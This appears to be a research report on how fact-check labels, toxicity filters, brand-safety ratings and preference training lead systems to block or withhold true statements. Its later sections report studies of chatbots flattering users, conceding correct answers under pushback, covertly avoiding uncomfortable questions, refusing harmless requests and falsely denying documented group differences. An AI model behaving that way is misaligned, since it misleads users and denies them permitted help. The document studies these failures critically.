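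### Why true verdicts are scarce

In several of these cases, the dataset lacked true examples of some kind, and fact-checkers don't supply many. Wack and Warren (2026), in *Fact-check?*, cite a count in which only 11% of PolitiFact's articles and 29% of those on Snopes, another American fact-checking site, rated a claim "true" or "mostly true". They also analysed about 116,000 verdicts from 39 fact-checking organisations and found that 8% were "true", or 11% with "mostly true" included. The share fell from 13% in 2015–2018 to 5% in 2022–2024.

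Fact-checkers have limited time, and they may think it better spent on a false claim that is spreading fast than on a true one. Wisconsin Watch answers readers' questions with a yes or no, and 73.7% of its verdicts in the collection were "true". This is only one newsroom, but it suggests that "true" verdicts are scarce in good part because of how fact-checkers choose claims.

The scarcity affects a filter even if every verdict is right. Suppose a builder trains on an archive in which 90% of the claims are false. A claim whose wording is equally common among true and false claims will score 0.9. To score 0.5, its wording would have to be nine times as common among true claims as among false ones. Builders can correct for this by giving the true claims more weight, but extra weight can't supply kinds of true claim that the archive lacks. Fact-checkers presumably also pick true claims that sounded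 doubtful, so a filter can learn little about ordinary true posts like the nurse's, even from the claims rated true.

Wack and Warren wanted to know how much of what people doubt is true. On the social network X, users can reply to a post and ask Grok, the network's AI assistant, whether it is true. The researchers sampled 47,899 such requests from January and February 2026. Grok rated 19,042 of the posts in their final sample as either true or false, and it rated 51.4% of those as true.

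That figure depends on Grok's judgment, which is a serious limitation. In an earlier study that Wack and Warren describe, an older version of Grok agreed with a professional fact-checker on 57.9% of verdicts. The fact-checkers agreed with one another only 59.3% of the time, so people may be no more consistent. Where Perplexity, another AI system with web search, could reach a verdict, it agreed with 84% of Grok's "true" verdicts and 80% of its "false" ones. But both systems may rely on the same web pages and make the same mistakes.

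The sample covers only two months on one network and people who chose to ask Grok. Some of them were mocking whoever wrote the post, but leaving out insincere requests raised the share judged true only from 51.4% to 53.2%. The sample also lacks posts that disappeared before the researchers collected them, which may have been false more often. The comparison with fact-checkers is a little uneven too, because the 51.4% leaves out posts on which Grok gave a mixed answer or none. Of all the posts that got an answer, Grok judged 40.0% true.

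Still, if only 11% of the 19,042 posts were true, the same share as PolitiFact's, Grok could have rated 51.4% true only by calling at least 45% of the false ones true. Perplexity's answers give no sign of errors on that scale. The share of true posts among those people question would therefore be far higher than in the fact-checkers' archives used to train a filter.

### What a wrong flag does to readers

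Many platforms add warnings to flagged posts instead of deleting them. Wack and Warren cite a review which found that warning labels make people less likely to believe or share false claims, and Saju and colleagues cite research in which warnings worked even on people who distrust fact-checkers. A reader who hasn't checked a claim usually can't tell a mistaken warning from a correct one, so a warning on the nurse's post would very likely make people doubt it.

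In a 2025 analysis of 67 experimental articles, Pfänder and Altay found that people were worse at recognising true news than false news. Wrongly flagging a true post makes readers even more likely to disbelieve it.

Warnings can also change how people see unlabelled posts. Pennycook and colleagues found in 2020 that labelling some false headlines made unlabelled ones seem more accurate, which makes the false posts that a filter misses more believable. In survey experiments by Hoes and colleagues (2024), fact-checks, media literacy lessons and news coverage of misinformation all reduced belief in false information but also made factual information seem less credible. So a filter's warnings may make people less likely to believe true posts, even when every flag is correct.

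Visible flags on true posts seem to be uncommon on X, at least among the posts that people asked Grok about. Of the posts Grok rated true, 1.6% carried a public note from other users calling them misleading. Some of these notes may be fair, since 37.4% of them concerned framing, missing context, outdated information or minor details rather than the central claim.

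## What happens when labels record offence or harm as judged by people or language models?

Publisher ratings and fact-checks are meant to measure reliability or truth, but many filters that act on news, testimony and factual argument are trained on labels that record whether people found a text offensive or harmful.

The best-known example is Perspective API, a free service from Google's subsidiary Jigsaw that has scored comments for "toxicity" since 2017. *Bye Bye Perspective API* (Hartmann, Tonneau and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 241 papers that used or studied it. At its peak, the API handled 500 million requests a day, and publishers including the *New York Times* built it into their comment systems. Jigsaw defines a toxic comment as rude, disrespectful or unreasonable and likely to make people leave the discussion. The definition doesn't mention truth, though a rater might call a false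 claim "unreasonable".

Suppose annotators give such a label to a share f of the posts with a certain text, whether the posts are true or false. In the equation that relates labels to falsehood, w is then f and m is 1 − f, so

P(L = 1 | x) = f · q(x) + f · (1 − q(x)) = f.

When labels record offence or harm, what the filter learns to predict no longer depends on q(x), the probability that the post is false. The platform in the example has 10,000 posts, 500 of them false. If true and false posts are equally likely to be rude, a filter that blocks 1,000 posts for rudeness blocks about 950 true posts and 50 false ones. The filter that predicted publisher ratings also blocked 1,000 posts, but only 700 of those were true. If false posts tend to be ruder, the rudeness filter blocks somewhat fewer than 950 true posts.

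The following studies compared filters with human raters or with one another. None measured truth, so they can't show how often a filter blocks true items. Most can show how often a filter blocks comments that people found inoffensive. Blocking such a comment is a mistake given the filter's purpose, whether the comment is a true report, a false one or just an opinion.

### What the raters had to decide

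Small differences in the question put to raters change the label. Jigsaw's public definition says a toxic comment must be both rude and likely to make people leave a discussion. Hartmann and colleagues point out that the instructions to raters require only one of the two. A rater who followed them could label a polite comment toxic because it was upsetting enough to drive readers away, as an accurate account of an assault may be.

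Labels also depend on whether raters describe a text or apply a rule to it. *Judging facts, judging norms* (Balagopalan, Madras and colleagues, 2023) tested this with four invented codes of conduct, for office clothing, school meals, dogs in apartment buildings and comments on a forum. Each code forbade three features, such as obscene language in a comment. For each code, the researchers collected 2,000 images or short texts and had two groups of 20 people judge every one. The first group never saw the code and only said which features were present, and the researchers counted a violation whenever a person found at least one. The second group read the code and said whether the item broke it.

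In all four settings, people who only described features produced more violations than people who applied the rule, although logically the two procedures should give the same result. The average gap was between 15 and 20 percentage points for meals and dogs, and less than 8 points for clothing and comments. It remained when the researchers told describers what the features were for, such as deciding whether a comment was "respectful". Balagopalan and colleagues suggest, but didn't test, that people who apply a rule give others the benefit of the doubt because a wrong verdict can hurt someone, which a wrong description usually can't.

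The researchers then trained models on both kinds of label and compared the results with the verdicts of people who had applied the rule. Models trained on descriptive labels wrongly found violations more often in every setting. Their loss of accuracy was about what random errors in 20% to 40% of the training labels would have caused. For comments, switching a small model from descriptive labels to labels from people who had applied the rule raised its accuracy by 5.5%, while keeping the descriptive labels and using a larger model raised it by only 2.1%. The results for comments varied widely between models, so they are weaker evidence than the results for images.

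Balagopalan and colleagues give Perspective as a real example of the practice. Raters who answer "Is this comment toxic?" are describing the comment, but a site that removes every comment scoring above a threshold treats their answers as decisions about removal. If the raters would have been more lenient when deciding what to remove, the site's filter will remove comments they would have kept.

### Testimony and argument among the flagged comments

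In Jigsaw's early tests, Perspective scored the sentence "I am a gay man" as toxic, though it is true when a gay man says it and insults nobody. Jigsaw published this failure itself and ran a public competition on the problem. Later studies cited by Hartmann and colleagues found that Perspective also over-flagged African-American English and replies arguing against hate speech. Hartmann and colleagues suspect that it relied on surface features such as identity words and dialect. These are the same kind of shortcut as the politicians' names in the misinformation datasets.

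More recent detectors make similar mistakes. *Anti-AI in the Wild* (2026) used a language model to find toxic posts in Reddit communities that discuss AI. The model flagged 32 of 654 posts that people had labeled non-toxic, or about 5%. Thirteen of these criticised AI products or companies in strong words, nine disagreed with the other side without insulting it, and three reported harassment by the other side. The remaining seven were jokes, satire, quotations or remarks people made about themselves. Three reports of harassment are too few to estimate a rate, but people who report abuse often have to repeat it, and a filter that looks for abusive words will then find them in the victim's post.

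*Beyond Accuracy* (2026) tested a classifier on 4,000 comments from Civil Comments, a large archive of reader comments on news articles. The classifier wrongly flagged 118 of the 3,684 non-toxic comments, or 3.2%. Because toxic comments were rare, those 118 made up 38% of everything it flagged. According to the paper, they were political or emotional comments that contained no harassment.

Some of this filtering happens before a chatbot is trained. According to Hartmann and colleagues, Google and DeepMind have reported scoring training text with Perspective and dropping what it flagged. The model then cannot learn from any true statements in the dropped text. The people who wrote them have no way to notice the removal or appeal it, unlike someone whose comment disappears from a website.

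### Language models take over the labelling

Jigsaw is shutting Perspective down on December 31, 2026. In its *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period*, Jigsaw cites advances in AI and lower demand for a separate tool. Language models are already replacing Perspective. In *Discourse Google Perspective API*, a thread on software maker Discourse's forum, one participant writes that "our customers" use a language-model feature that does the same job and adapts to each community.

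When a language model does the labelling, whoever writes the prompt chooses the definition of offence or harm. In *"You" Is Not Toxic*, Yue and Vance (2026) measured the effect of this choice on 22,309 Reddit comments. Anthropic's Claude Haiku 5.5 flagged 47.6% of them when the prompt asked about toxicity and 14.8% when it asked about hate speech. Human annotators had marked 23.6% as hate speech. These rates are far above those of an ordinary forum because the researchers who built the dataset had searched for conversations with hateful keywords.

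The two rates should differ, since an insult can be toxic without being hate speech. But if a platform's policy forbids only hate speech and an engineer writes "toxic" in the prompt, the filter would remove more than three times as many of these comments as it would if the prompt asked about hate speech.

### The word "you"

Yue and Vance's main experiment used 1.25 million comments from the Civil Comments archive. Crowd raters, usually four per comment, had judged each comment without seeing what it replied to. The researchers counted a comment as non-toxic if fewer than half of its raters had called it toxic, then asked language models the same question the raters had answered. The table shows the share of non-toxic comments that each labeler flagged. In the table, "you" includes related words such as "your" and "yourself".

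| Labeler | No "you" | Four or more |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 12.1% | 50.9% |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 16.5% | 51.5% |
| Detoxify, a classifier trained on data from Jigsaw | 2.6% | 8.4% |
| A single human rater, judged against the others | 5.9% | 10.0% |

Yue and Vance also found the pattern among comments of similar length, so length doesn't explain it. Haiku's rate still rose from 8.3% to 42.9% among comments that no rater had marked as toxic or insulting in any way, so mild rudeness that most raters overlooked doesn't explain it either.

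The Claude models flag many comments overall. Haiku flagged 22% of all comments as toxic, against 7.6% for the crowd. The researchers therefore also compared seven language models at thresholds where each flagged about as many comments as the crowd did. Each model flagged non-toxic comments with four or more second-person words at least 3.3 times as often as those with none. The ratio for a single human rater is 1.7. Detoxify, an older kind of classifier, shares the tendency, with a ratio of 3.2, but it flags so few comments overall that it wrongly flags far fewer harmless ones.

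People who write "you" four times may well be quarrelling, so these figures alone don't show that the word causes the flags. To test whether it does, Yue and Vance used a fixed rule to change "you" to "they" or "them" and left the rest of the comment alone. Haiku had called "I recommend you also read this awesome article" toxic, but it called the sentence non-toxic when "they" replaced "you".

Among clearly non-toxic replies at least two levels down in a thread, changing "you" to the third person lowered the share that Haiku flagged from 28.4% to 19.5%. In other such replies, changing "they" to "you" raised the share from 9.8% to 14.6%. No person rated the rewritten comments, and the rewriting rule produces some clumsy sentences. But the result was similar when Sonnet paraphrased the first set of replies in natural English. Haiku flagged 26.7% of the paraphrases that kept "you" and 18.1%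 of those in the third person.

So the pronoun alone can change the verdict, but it explains only part of the pattern. In non-toxic comments with four or more second-person words, the rewrite lowered Haiku's rate by 12 points, but the gap between those comments and ones with no second-person words is about 39 points. The rest of the gap presumably comes from what people do when they address each other, such as disagreeing or asking pointed questions.

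This matters most in the middle of an argument. Among non-toxic comments, 23% of those that open a thread contain a second-person word, compared with 61% of those six or more replies down. Toxicity falls by 0.12 percentage points with each level of reply according to the crowd's labels, but rises by 0.93 points according to Haiku's. Rewriting the pronouns removed two thirds of this false rise. A filter built on Haiku's labels would therefore remove more from discussions where people answer and correct one another. Suppose someone doubts the nurse's post and the nurse replies, "You weren't there, and you can ask your own clinic if you doubt me." That reply contains four second-person words, and Haiku flagged about half of the harmless comments with that many.

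### Showing the model what a reply answers

The false rise grew from 1.29 to 1.59 points per level among replies when Yue and Vance showed the model the earlier comment, which should have made it clear that "you" is just how people talk in a reply. With the earlier comment included, Haiku flagged 27.5% of non-toxic replies. Without it, Haiku flagged 18.8% of non-toxic comments, although that figure includes comments that open a thread.

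In an earlier project, by contrast, people called fewer of these replies toxic when they could also see the comments being answered. New raters who saw both called 1.2% of 9,903 replies toxic, compared with 7.2% for the original raters, who had seen only the replies.

The rewriting experiment gives a partial explanation. When the model is given both comments, either may address someone, and its false flags are concentrated where both do. Yet rewriting the pronouns in both comments removed only a quarter of the false rise among replies where either comment addressed someone, so Haiku must also be responding to something else in the exchange. It may be treating signs of a dispute as signs of abuse, but Yue and Vance don't establish what those signs are.

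Changing the instructions didn't solve the problem either. Adding a sentence saying that addressing someone directly is not by itself toxic increased the false rise by 0.26 points per level, and letting Haiku reason at length before answering increased it by 0.83.

The only commercial models in the study were Claude models, and all the comments were in English. The bias was also smaller on other data. When asked a question that matched each dataset's own labels, Haiku flagged harmless comments with "you" 3 to 8 points more often than those without it on Reddit, Wikipedia's discussion pages and the social network Gab, compared with 17 points on the news comments. In conversations between people and chatbots, a second-person word made no overall difference. A platform could easily miss such a bias, because a model can have it and still agree closely with human labels overall, as Yue and Vance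 prove.

### News that advertisers avoid

Harm labels affect true reporting most directly in advertising. Advertisers pay "brand safety" companies to rate web pages so that their ads don't appear beside violence, drugs or hate speech. An article rated unsafe stays online, but its publisher can lose the ad income from it.

*Inconsistencies in Classification of Online News Articles* (Smith, Grossman and colleagues, 2026) collected the ratings that three such companies gave to 3,219 articles on 51 popular news sites. Of these articles, 44% were rated unsafe by at least one company. The share was 52% on general and breaking news sites and 33% on sites about a single subject, such as business or law. An article counted as unsafe if it fell into at least one risk category, even at low risk, but an advertiser may care about only a few categories. The researchers could see ratings only where publishers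 had built them into their pages, so rates may differ on other news sites.

Many of these ratings were probably correct by the companies' own standards. A report on a war is about death and injury, so a label for that subject fits it however accurate the reporting is. The categories also include infectious diseases and negative news about pharmaceuticals. If a local paper reported that three people fainted after their flu shots, a rating system could flag the story just for describing what happened.

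Other ratings were plainly wrong. Integral Ad Science, the strictest of the three companies, rated an article about an update to Samsung's Galaxy phones as high risk for drugs, and one about a planned Arizona highway as medium risk for adult content. Oracle flagged a *New Yorker* article about Black identity as crime.

When two of the companies rated the same article, their overall verdicts differed 23% of the time, and when all three did, at least one differed from the others 42% of the time. Some disagreement is natural because Integral Ad Science uses 29 categories and Oracle only ten, but the companies also disagreed within shared categories. When at least one company flagged an article for hate speech, another that checked for hate speech rated it safe in 27 of 31 cases. A publisher trying to avoid unsafe ratings could hardly work out what to change.

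Smith and colleagues measured how consistent the ratings were. They had no verified safety labels to compare the ratings with, and they didn't check whether the articles were true. But a rough calculation suggests that the ratings affect a great deal of true reporting. Suppose that a tenth of the articles were false, which seems high for sites such as *Forbes* and Bloomberg. Suppose also that every false article was among the 1,416 that at least one company rated unsafe. The remaining 1,094 of those 1,416 would then make up 38% of all the true articles in the sample.

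## How do preference-trained models come to withhold or disfavour true statements?

Toxicity filters and brand-safety ratings act on existing text, whereas training a chatbot on people's preferences changes which statements it produces. This training can suppress true statements without anyone deciding to, if raters like other answers even a little better.

### From a rater's choice to a chatbot's habits

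A reward model scores answers so that the difference between two scores predicts how often raters will prefer one answer to the other. It is usually a language model modified to output a single number. The prediction uses the Bradley–Terry model, P(A beats B) = σ(r(A) − r(B)).

Suppose someone asks a chatbot whether a flu shot can make people faint. Answer A is "Yes, some people faint after injections, including flu shots." Answer B is "Flu shots are very safe. Talk to your doctor if you have concerns." Neither is false, but only A answers the question. Of 100 raters, 30 prefer A and 70 prefer B, perhaps because B sounds kinder or less likely to discourage vaccination.

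Training therefore moves the scores towards σ(r(B) − r(A)) = 0.7, which puts B ahead by ln(70/30), or about 0.85 points. The calculation uses only the raters' choices, so the margin would be the same if B were false and raters still chose it 70% of the time.

Developers next tune the chatbot towards high scores, with a penalty for straying from its earlier version. Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*, give the ideal result of this step. If the earlier version produces answer y to question x with probability π_base(y | x), the tuned one produces it with probability

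π_tuned(y | x) = π_base(y | x) · e^(β · r(x, y)) / Z,

where Z makes the probabilities add up to 1, and β is larger when the penalty for straying is weaker. Suppose the chatbot originally gave A and B equally often and never said anything else. With β = 1, it would now give A 30% of the time, matching the raters. With β = 4, it would give A about 3% of the time. So a true answer that nearly a third of raters preferred can almost disappear.

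Tuning would have promoted A just as much if the raters had favoured it, so preference training can also make a chatbot more truthful. Raters see only a tiny fraction of the questions people will ask. The reward model scores answers to the rest by their resemblance to answers the raters judged, so a mild preference for reassurance about flu shots may carry over to questions about other medicines.

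### One score for several qualities

Accuracy, approval, comfort and apparent safety all count toward a single score, so strength in some can make up for weakness in another. Suppose being true adds 0.25 to an answer's score, agreeing with the user adds 0.20, and a reassuring tone adds 0.15. If two answers differ only in truth, raters then prefer the true one 56% of the time. If only the false answer agrees with the user and sounds reassuring, they prefer the true one just 47.5% of the time. The raters in this example value truth, but less than the other two qualities combined.

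Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, estimated such weights from real choices. Sycophancy is the tendency to tell users what they want to hear. The researchers took 15,000 pairs of answers that Anthropic had collected to train helpful chatbots, and had GPT-4 compare each pair on 23 features, such as which answer was more truthful or more empathetic. They then predicted the raters' choices with

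P(A preferred to B) = σ(α₁φ₁ + α₂φ₂ + … + α₂₃φ₂₃),

where φ is +1 if A has more of a feature, −1 if B does and 0 if neither does, and α is the feature's weight. This simple model predicted 71.3% of new choices, about as many as a reward model with 52 billion parameters. Both truthfulness and agreement with the user's beliefs made an answer more likely to win. Agreement was consistently among the most predictive features, though no single feature moved the probability by more than about six percentage points.

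The researchers also tested a harder case, in which a user states one of 266 misconceptions and asks for a comment. The reward model behind Anthropic's Claude 2 scored an answer that endorsed the misconception above a bare correction 95% of the time. It usually scored a correction higher than the endorsement if the correction explained why the user was wrong, but on the most difficult misconceptions it still rated the endorsement higher 45% of the time. Human raters, who could not look anything up, also became less reliable as the misconceptions got harder. The endorsements were unusually persuasive because the researchers had picked each one as the best of 4,096 attempts. Still, the gap between the two kinds of correction suggests that whether a reward model favours a true statement depends a great deal on how much explanation comes with it.

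Chatbots of that period easily gave up true statements. When a user replied "I don't think that's right. Are you sure?", Claude 1.3 wrongly admitted to a mistake on 98% of questions. Preference training was probably not the only cause. Claude 2 already showed some sycophancy before the training stage that used the reward model, and choosing answers by the reward model's scores reduced some kinds of sycophancy.

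A newer study, *From Preference Data to Personalization*, weakens the idea that raters simply like flattery. Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026) don't count agreeing with a user who is right as sycophantic. They used a language model to grade how far each answer in three preference datasets agreed with the user, and whether the user's claim deserved agreement. One of the datasets was HH-RLHF, the Anthropic collection from which Sharma and colleagues had drawn their pairs. The grader matched human judgments about 92% of the time.

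| Dataset | Preferred answer agreed more | Both agreed equally | Preferred answer agreed less |
|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF | 35.5% | 39.6% | 24.9% |
| Chatbot Arena | 28.4% | 51.8% | 19.8% |
| Community Alignment | 15.8% | 69.8% | 14.3% |

Much of the lead for agreeable answers came from cases where the user was right. On accurate factual claims, the more agreeable answer led by about 14 percentage points in the first two datasets. The datasets differed most on mistaken claims about morals and relationships. There the agreeable answer led by 23.4 points in Chatbot Arena, where ordinary users vote for the answer they prefer, but trailed by 2.3 points in Community Alignment, which recruited annotators in five countries to study differences in values. Whether raters favour a true but unwelcome answer can therefore depend on who they are and what they think they have been asked to judge.

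Preference data can cause problems even when they reward agreement for good reasons. If most users in the dataset are right, a model can score well simply by agreeing with them, and Bhattacharjee and colleagues warn that it may learn to agree whether or not the user is right.

Language models increasingly do the rating themselves, following a written rubric. The same researchers picked 20 values from thousands that seemed likely to make such a judge favour sycophancy, including empathy, supportiveness and social harmony. They then trained a small model, Llama 3.2 3B, on rubrics that either stressed or played down each value. Stressing the value raised the rate of unwarranted agreement by about three percentage points. This effect is modest given that the values were chosen as likely causes, and randomly chosen values raised the rate in some cases and lowered it in others. Across 14 finished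 models, putting a profile of the user just before the question raised unwarranted agreement by seven points without further training.

### Reward models trained on facts

If approval competes with accuracy, a natural remedy is to train the reward model on accuracy alone. Fulay, Brannon and colleagues (2024) tried this in *On the Relationship between Truth and Political Bias in Language Models* and got an unexpected result.

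Three existing reward models, trained on ordinary human preferences, each scored 13,855 pairs of political statements written by GPT-3.5. Each pair had one left-leaning and one right-leaning statement on the same topic. All three models gave the left-leaning statements higher scores on average. The researchers then trained new reward models to score correct statements above incorrect ones, using four datasets: common misconceptions, claims about Wikipedia entries, school science, and very obvious facts and falsehoods written by language models. They trained three sizes of the open model Pythia on each dataset. In 11 of the 12 combinations, the left-leaning statements again scored higher, and the gap usually grew with model size.

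Political material in the training data can't be the main explanation, because the researchers removed it before training the models behind the 11-of-12 result. A keyword search followed by a manual check had found it in about 2% of the misconceptions and less than 1% of each of the other datasets.

Another possible cause was style. For example, if false statements and right-leaning ones both used more negatives, a model could confuse the two. Fulay and colleagues therefore trained a very simple model that uses only short runs of words. It showed a similar lean when trained on the dataset of obvious facts, so style may explain the lean there. On the other three datasets, its scores had no clear relation to those of the larger models, and the researchers did not settle on a cause.

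The lean also varied by topic. The models favoured left-leaning statements most on climate, energy and labour unions. Both the existing and the fact-trained models favoured right-leaning statements on taxes, and the fact-trained models also did so on the death penalty.

These results are not evidence that reward models suppress conservative truths or that facts favour the left. Many political statements express a position, such as that taxes should be higher, which no experiment can show to be true or false. Where a statement does include a factual claim, as many about climate presumably do, it may deserve a higher score.

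Suppose a reward model adds b points for leaning left and t points for being true. It would score a false left-leaning statement above a true right-leaning one only if b is greater than t. Fulay and colleagues measured something like b, but on statements that nobody had sorted into true and false. Testing whether b exceeds t would require true and false statements of both leanings.

Nobody seems to have repeated the experiment directly. The 12 combinations are also not fully independent, because all of them began from the same family of models, and Christian and colleagues found that reward models inherit some of their values from the language models they are built on. They had ten leading reward models score every possible one-word answer to questions such as "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" Models built on Meta's Llama tended to favour words about freedom and achievement,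 while those built on Google's Gemma favoured words about love and relationships. The difference appeared even when developers had used identical preference data, and it was already present in the underlying language models.

A reward model trained on school science learns nothing about labour unions from its labels, so its scores on that subject may come from what the base model learned earlier. This explanation would fit the results of Fulay and colleagues, but it remains a guess until someone repeats their experiment with several families of models. *Measuring Political Preferences in AI Systems* (2025) gives it some indirect support. In that study, untuned models already produced mostly left-leaning policy recommendations, though these were usually milder than those of chatbots. Two models that developers had deliberately tuned, one to the right and one to the left, mostly leaned as intended.

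### Refusal, evasion and false denial

A chatbot can fail to state something true in several ways, and they affect its users differently.

| Behaviour | Reply to "Can a flu shot make people faint?" | What the user can notice |
|---|---|---|
| Refusal | "I can't discuss vaccine side effects." | That the chatbot is withholding an answer |
| Evasion | "Flu shots are very safe. Talk to your doctor if you have concerns." | That the question went unanswered, if they read closely |
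| False denial | "No, flu shots don't make people faint." | Nothing, unless they already know the answer |

A false denial is the most harmful of the three because it leaves the user with a false belief and no reason to check it, whereas a user who gets a refusal can ask somewhere else.

Researchers differ on which replies they count as refusals. Under the rubric in *Refuse without Refusal* (2026), human evaluators count a reply as a refusal if it "appears superficially helpful but ultimately withholds the core information requested". That includes the evasive reply in the table, which a search for phrases such as "I cannot" would miss. Two refusal rates are therefore hard to compare unless the researchers counted refusals in the same way.

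### How often chatbots refuse harmless requests

*The Refusal–Compliance Tradeoff* (2026) audited 21 models and found that their refusal rates for harmless requests still ranged from 0.26% to 40.70%. Many of these requests concerned persuasion, political disagreement or socially sensitive subjects. Llama-3-8B, for example, declined to create a website because it would feature "debatable content".

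Across the 21 models, the rate of needless refusals had almost no correlation with the rate of compliance with harmful requests (r = −0.03). Airavata, which refused the most harmless requests, still complied with 11.7% of harmful ones. So a developer may not have to accept many needless refusals to get a safe model. But a comparison between models can't rule out that making a single model more cautious would lead it to refuse more harmful and harmless requests alike.

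Refusal rates also depend heavily on the subject and the wording. *RefusalBench* (2026) tested requests from biological research. Claude Opus 4.7 refused the benign ones 92% of the time and Claude Sonnet 4.6 42% of the time, while models from Mistral, DeepSeek and Amazon refused almost nothing in the whole set. But one alternative framing of the requests raised the refusal rate of Amazon's model from 0.6% to 86.7%. The benign group contained only 12 prompts, each run five times, so the Claude percentages might change a good deal with other prompts.

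These figures count requests for help, and not every refused request would have led to a true statement. A refusal can also come from a separate filter that screens the user's question, so preference training may have played little part in it.

### Passages for and against a claim

Refusals could affect true statements more directly when a chatbot helps to check facts. In *(Fact) Check Your Bias*, Bakke and Heggelund (2025) studied a system that uses a language model to write imaginary fact-checking articles about a claim. The system then searches for real documents that resemble those articles, and another model judges the claim from the results. If the first model will only write articles against a claim, the search may return mostly evidence against it.

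The researchers asked the small version of Llama 3.1 to write passages supporting and refuting 500 real claims. The model refused at least once for 94 claims when asked to support them, but for only two when asked to refute them. In one refusal, about the claim that 5G causes COVID-19, it answered, "I can't assist you with that request."

A model that declines to argue that 5G causes COVID-19 withholds nothing true. The concern is that models may also decline to argue for true claims that sound like conspiracy theories or insults. Bakke and Heggelund's experiment shows that models are more willing to argue for some positions than others, but this may or may not affect true claims, because they didn't report how many of the 94 claims were true.

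It also had little effect on the outcome. Only 42% of the documents found using either the supporting or the refuting passages were found using both. Yet the share of claims given each verdict stayed within four percentage points of the original system's. The supporting passages caused the largest change, raising the share of "supported" verdicts from 28.4% to 32.4% despite the refusals.

One likely reason is that the model seldom refused to write every passage for a claim. The system requested eight passages per claim, and the 214 refusals averaged just over two for each of the 94 affected claims. The remaining passages could still guide the search. Refusals might do more harm in a system that relied on a single passage.

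### Avoiding the unwelcome question

Evasion is harder to count than refusal, because someone has to decide what a full answer would have contained. In *AI Revealed Preferences*, Wang, Lobanova and colleagues (2026) studied it indirectly by giving 20 language models pairs of questions and telling each model to pick the one it would prefer to answer, then answer it. They required the answer so that the choice would reveal more than simply asking the model what it likes.

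The questions came mostly from the website Quora. The researchers described 514 of them by 15 features, including how likely the asker was to find an honest answer unwelcome. They then used the Bradley–Terry formula again, with the chatbot in the rater's place, to estimate how much each feature raised or lowered a question's chance of being picked. They reported the results in Elo points, the units used for chess ratings.

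Questions rated "high" for unwelcome honesty scored 310 points lower than those rated "low", with the other features held constant. If two questions differed only in that respect, a model would pick the unwelcome one about 14% of the time, since

1 / (1 + 10^(310/400)) ≈ 0.14.

All 20 models showed the aversion. It was stronger than the aversion to questions with a high risk of harm (120 points) but weaker than the aversion to obscene questions (463 points). The models tended to prefer questions from people who sounded distressed, so a general aversion to emotional subjects does not explain the result.

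The main weakness is that the 20 models assigned the feature labels themselves, and the headline figure uses each model's own labels to explain its own choices. A model might rate a question as uncomfortable for the same reason that it avoids the question, whatever that reason is. The models agreed only moderately about this feature, scoring 0.57 on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance. They also saw it under the name "honesty tension", which the researchers later changed to "uncomfortable truth", a phrase with a slightly different meaning.

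When Wang and colleagues replaced each model's labels with the most common label among all 20 models, such questions still ranked among the least popular. But across all the features, scores from the two sets of labels correlated at only 0.64, and this feature's score depended especially on which set was used. The direction of the effect is therefore more trustworthy than its size.

Wang and colleagues call the pattern "covert sycophancy" and suggest that preference training led models to flatter covertly instead of openly. They couldn't test this because they had no untuned models for comparison. The experiment also doesn't show that chatbots withhold true answers in ordinary use, where a user asks one question and the model can't choose a different one. Testing that would require checking whether models answer unwelcome questions less honestly or less completely. The result is more directly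 relevant to AI agents that choose their own tasks, since an agent can pass over an awkward question without leaving a refusal for anyone to notice.

### Denying differences between groups

Some of the clearest examples of false denial concern differences between groups of people. Developers have good reason to discourage prejudice, but a rater or a test may count any mention of a difference as prejudiced, even when the difference is documented.

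In *Fairness through Difference Awareness*, Wang, Phan and colleagues (2025) reviewed 37 tests of fairness in language models and found that 32 rewarded treating all groups alike. They wrote 16,000 questions to test whether models can tell when groups differ. Half the questions are factual. One asks whether white or Black workers were overrepresented in a certain job in 2020, with "neither" as a third option. Others concern American law, which at the time the test was written required men but not women to register for the draft.

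They tested ten models in late 2024. GPT-4o and Gemma-2 9B were the fairest by the older tests, with scores close to the maximum, but they seldom scored above 0.75 on the new questions, where guessing would score 0.33. More capable models were no better at recognising real differences. The models rarely refused to answer, so the low scores come from wrong answers.

A model that gives a wrong answer may not know the right one. Huang, Yan and colleagues (2025), in *Fact-or-Fair*, asked six language models which group had the highest or lowest value on 19 American statistics, such as income, life expectancy and voter turnout. The models were right on 84% to 97% of questions about men and women, but on only 40% to 55% of those about four racial groups, where guessing would get 25%. They suggest that agencies define racial categories differently, which would make the correct answers harder to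 learn. If the models were suppressing awkward facts in general, they would presumably have done badly on the questions about sex too.

Wang, Phan and colleagues have better evidence of denial, because they asked the same models the same questions with and without an instruction to be unbiased. One model correctly answered that women were overrepresented in an occupation, but answered that neither sex was when it was told to be fair. Ignorance can't explain the wrong answer, since the model had already given the right one. Such instructions lowered scores in nearly every test, though by much less on factual questions than on questions about values. The exception was a set of factual questions about which religious groups could claim asylum.

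The instruction came in the prompt, so this isn't direct evidence about preference training. But a reward can create the same pressure. *Fact-or-Fair* proves that accuracy limits how evenly a model can spread its answers across groups. With two groups, a model that always names the correct one scores 0 for evenness, and a model that guesses at random can score 1. Huang and colleagues want evenness only when a question is about an individual, such as which of several shoppers is likely to have stolen something. A reward that also favoured evenness on questions about statistics would penalise every correct answer.

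*Do LLMs Really Lack Difference Awareness?* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) suggests that models can often recognise relevant differences but default to equal treatment as a shortcut. The researchers had ten models, including GPT-5.6 Luna, decide whether a difference between groups mattered before answering the question. This gave the best results in 28 of 40 comparisons with four other ways of prompting. Many of the failures therefore seem to depend on how the question is put, and a developer may be able to reduce them without retraining the model. But the researchers used only the half of the benchmark that concerns values, where the "correct" answer to a question about affirmative action, for instance, is itself a political judgment. They left out the factual half because a model can fail it through lack of knowledge, so their results don't show how often newer models deny documented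 differences.

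## How does a filter's scope widen after launch, and is that always a mistake?

A filter can block few true statements when it launches and many more a year later. Reviewers' judgments may drift, retraining may build on old mistakes, the facts may change after someone labels a statement, or the filter's operator may rewrite its policy. Some of these changes are plainly mistakes, but others are deliberate, and people disagree about whether they are wise.

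### When false posts become rare

Levari, Gilbert and colleagues (2018), in *Prevalence-induced concept change in human judgment*, studied how people's judgments change when the thing they are looking for becomes rare. They showed students 1,000 dots, one at a time, ranging from very purple to very blue, and asked whether each was blue. For some students, they gradually cut the share of dots in the blue half of the range from 50% to 6%. These students began to call dots blue that they had earlier called not blue. The judgments of students who saw a steady mix didn't change.

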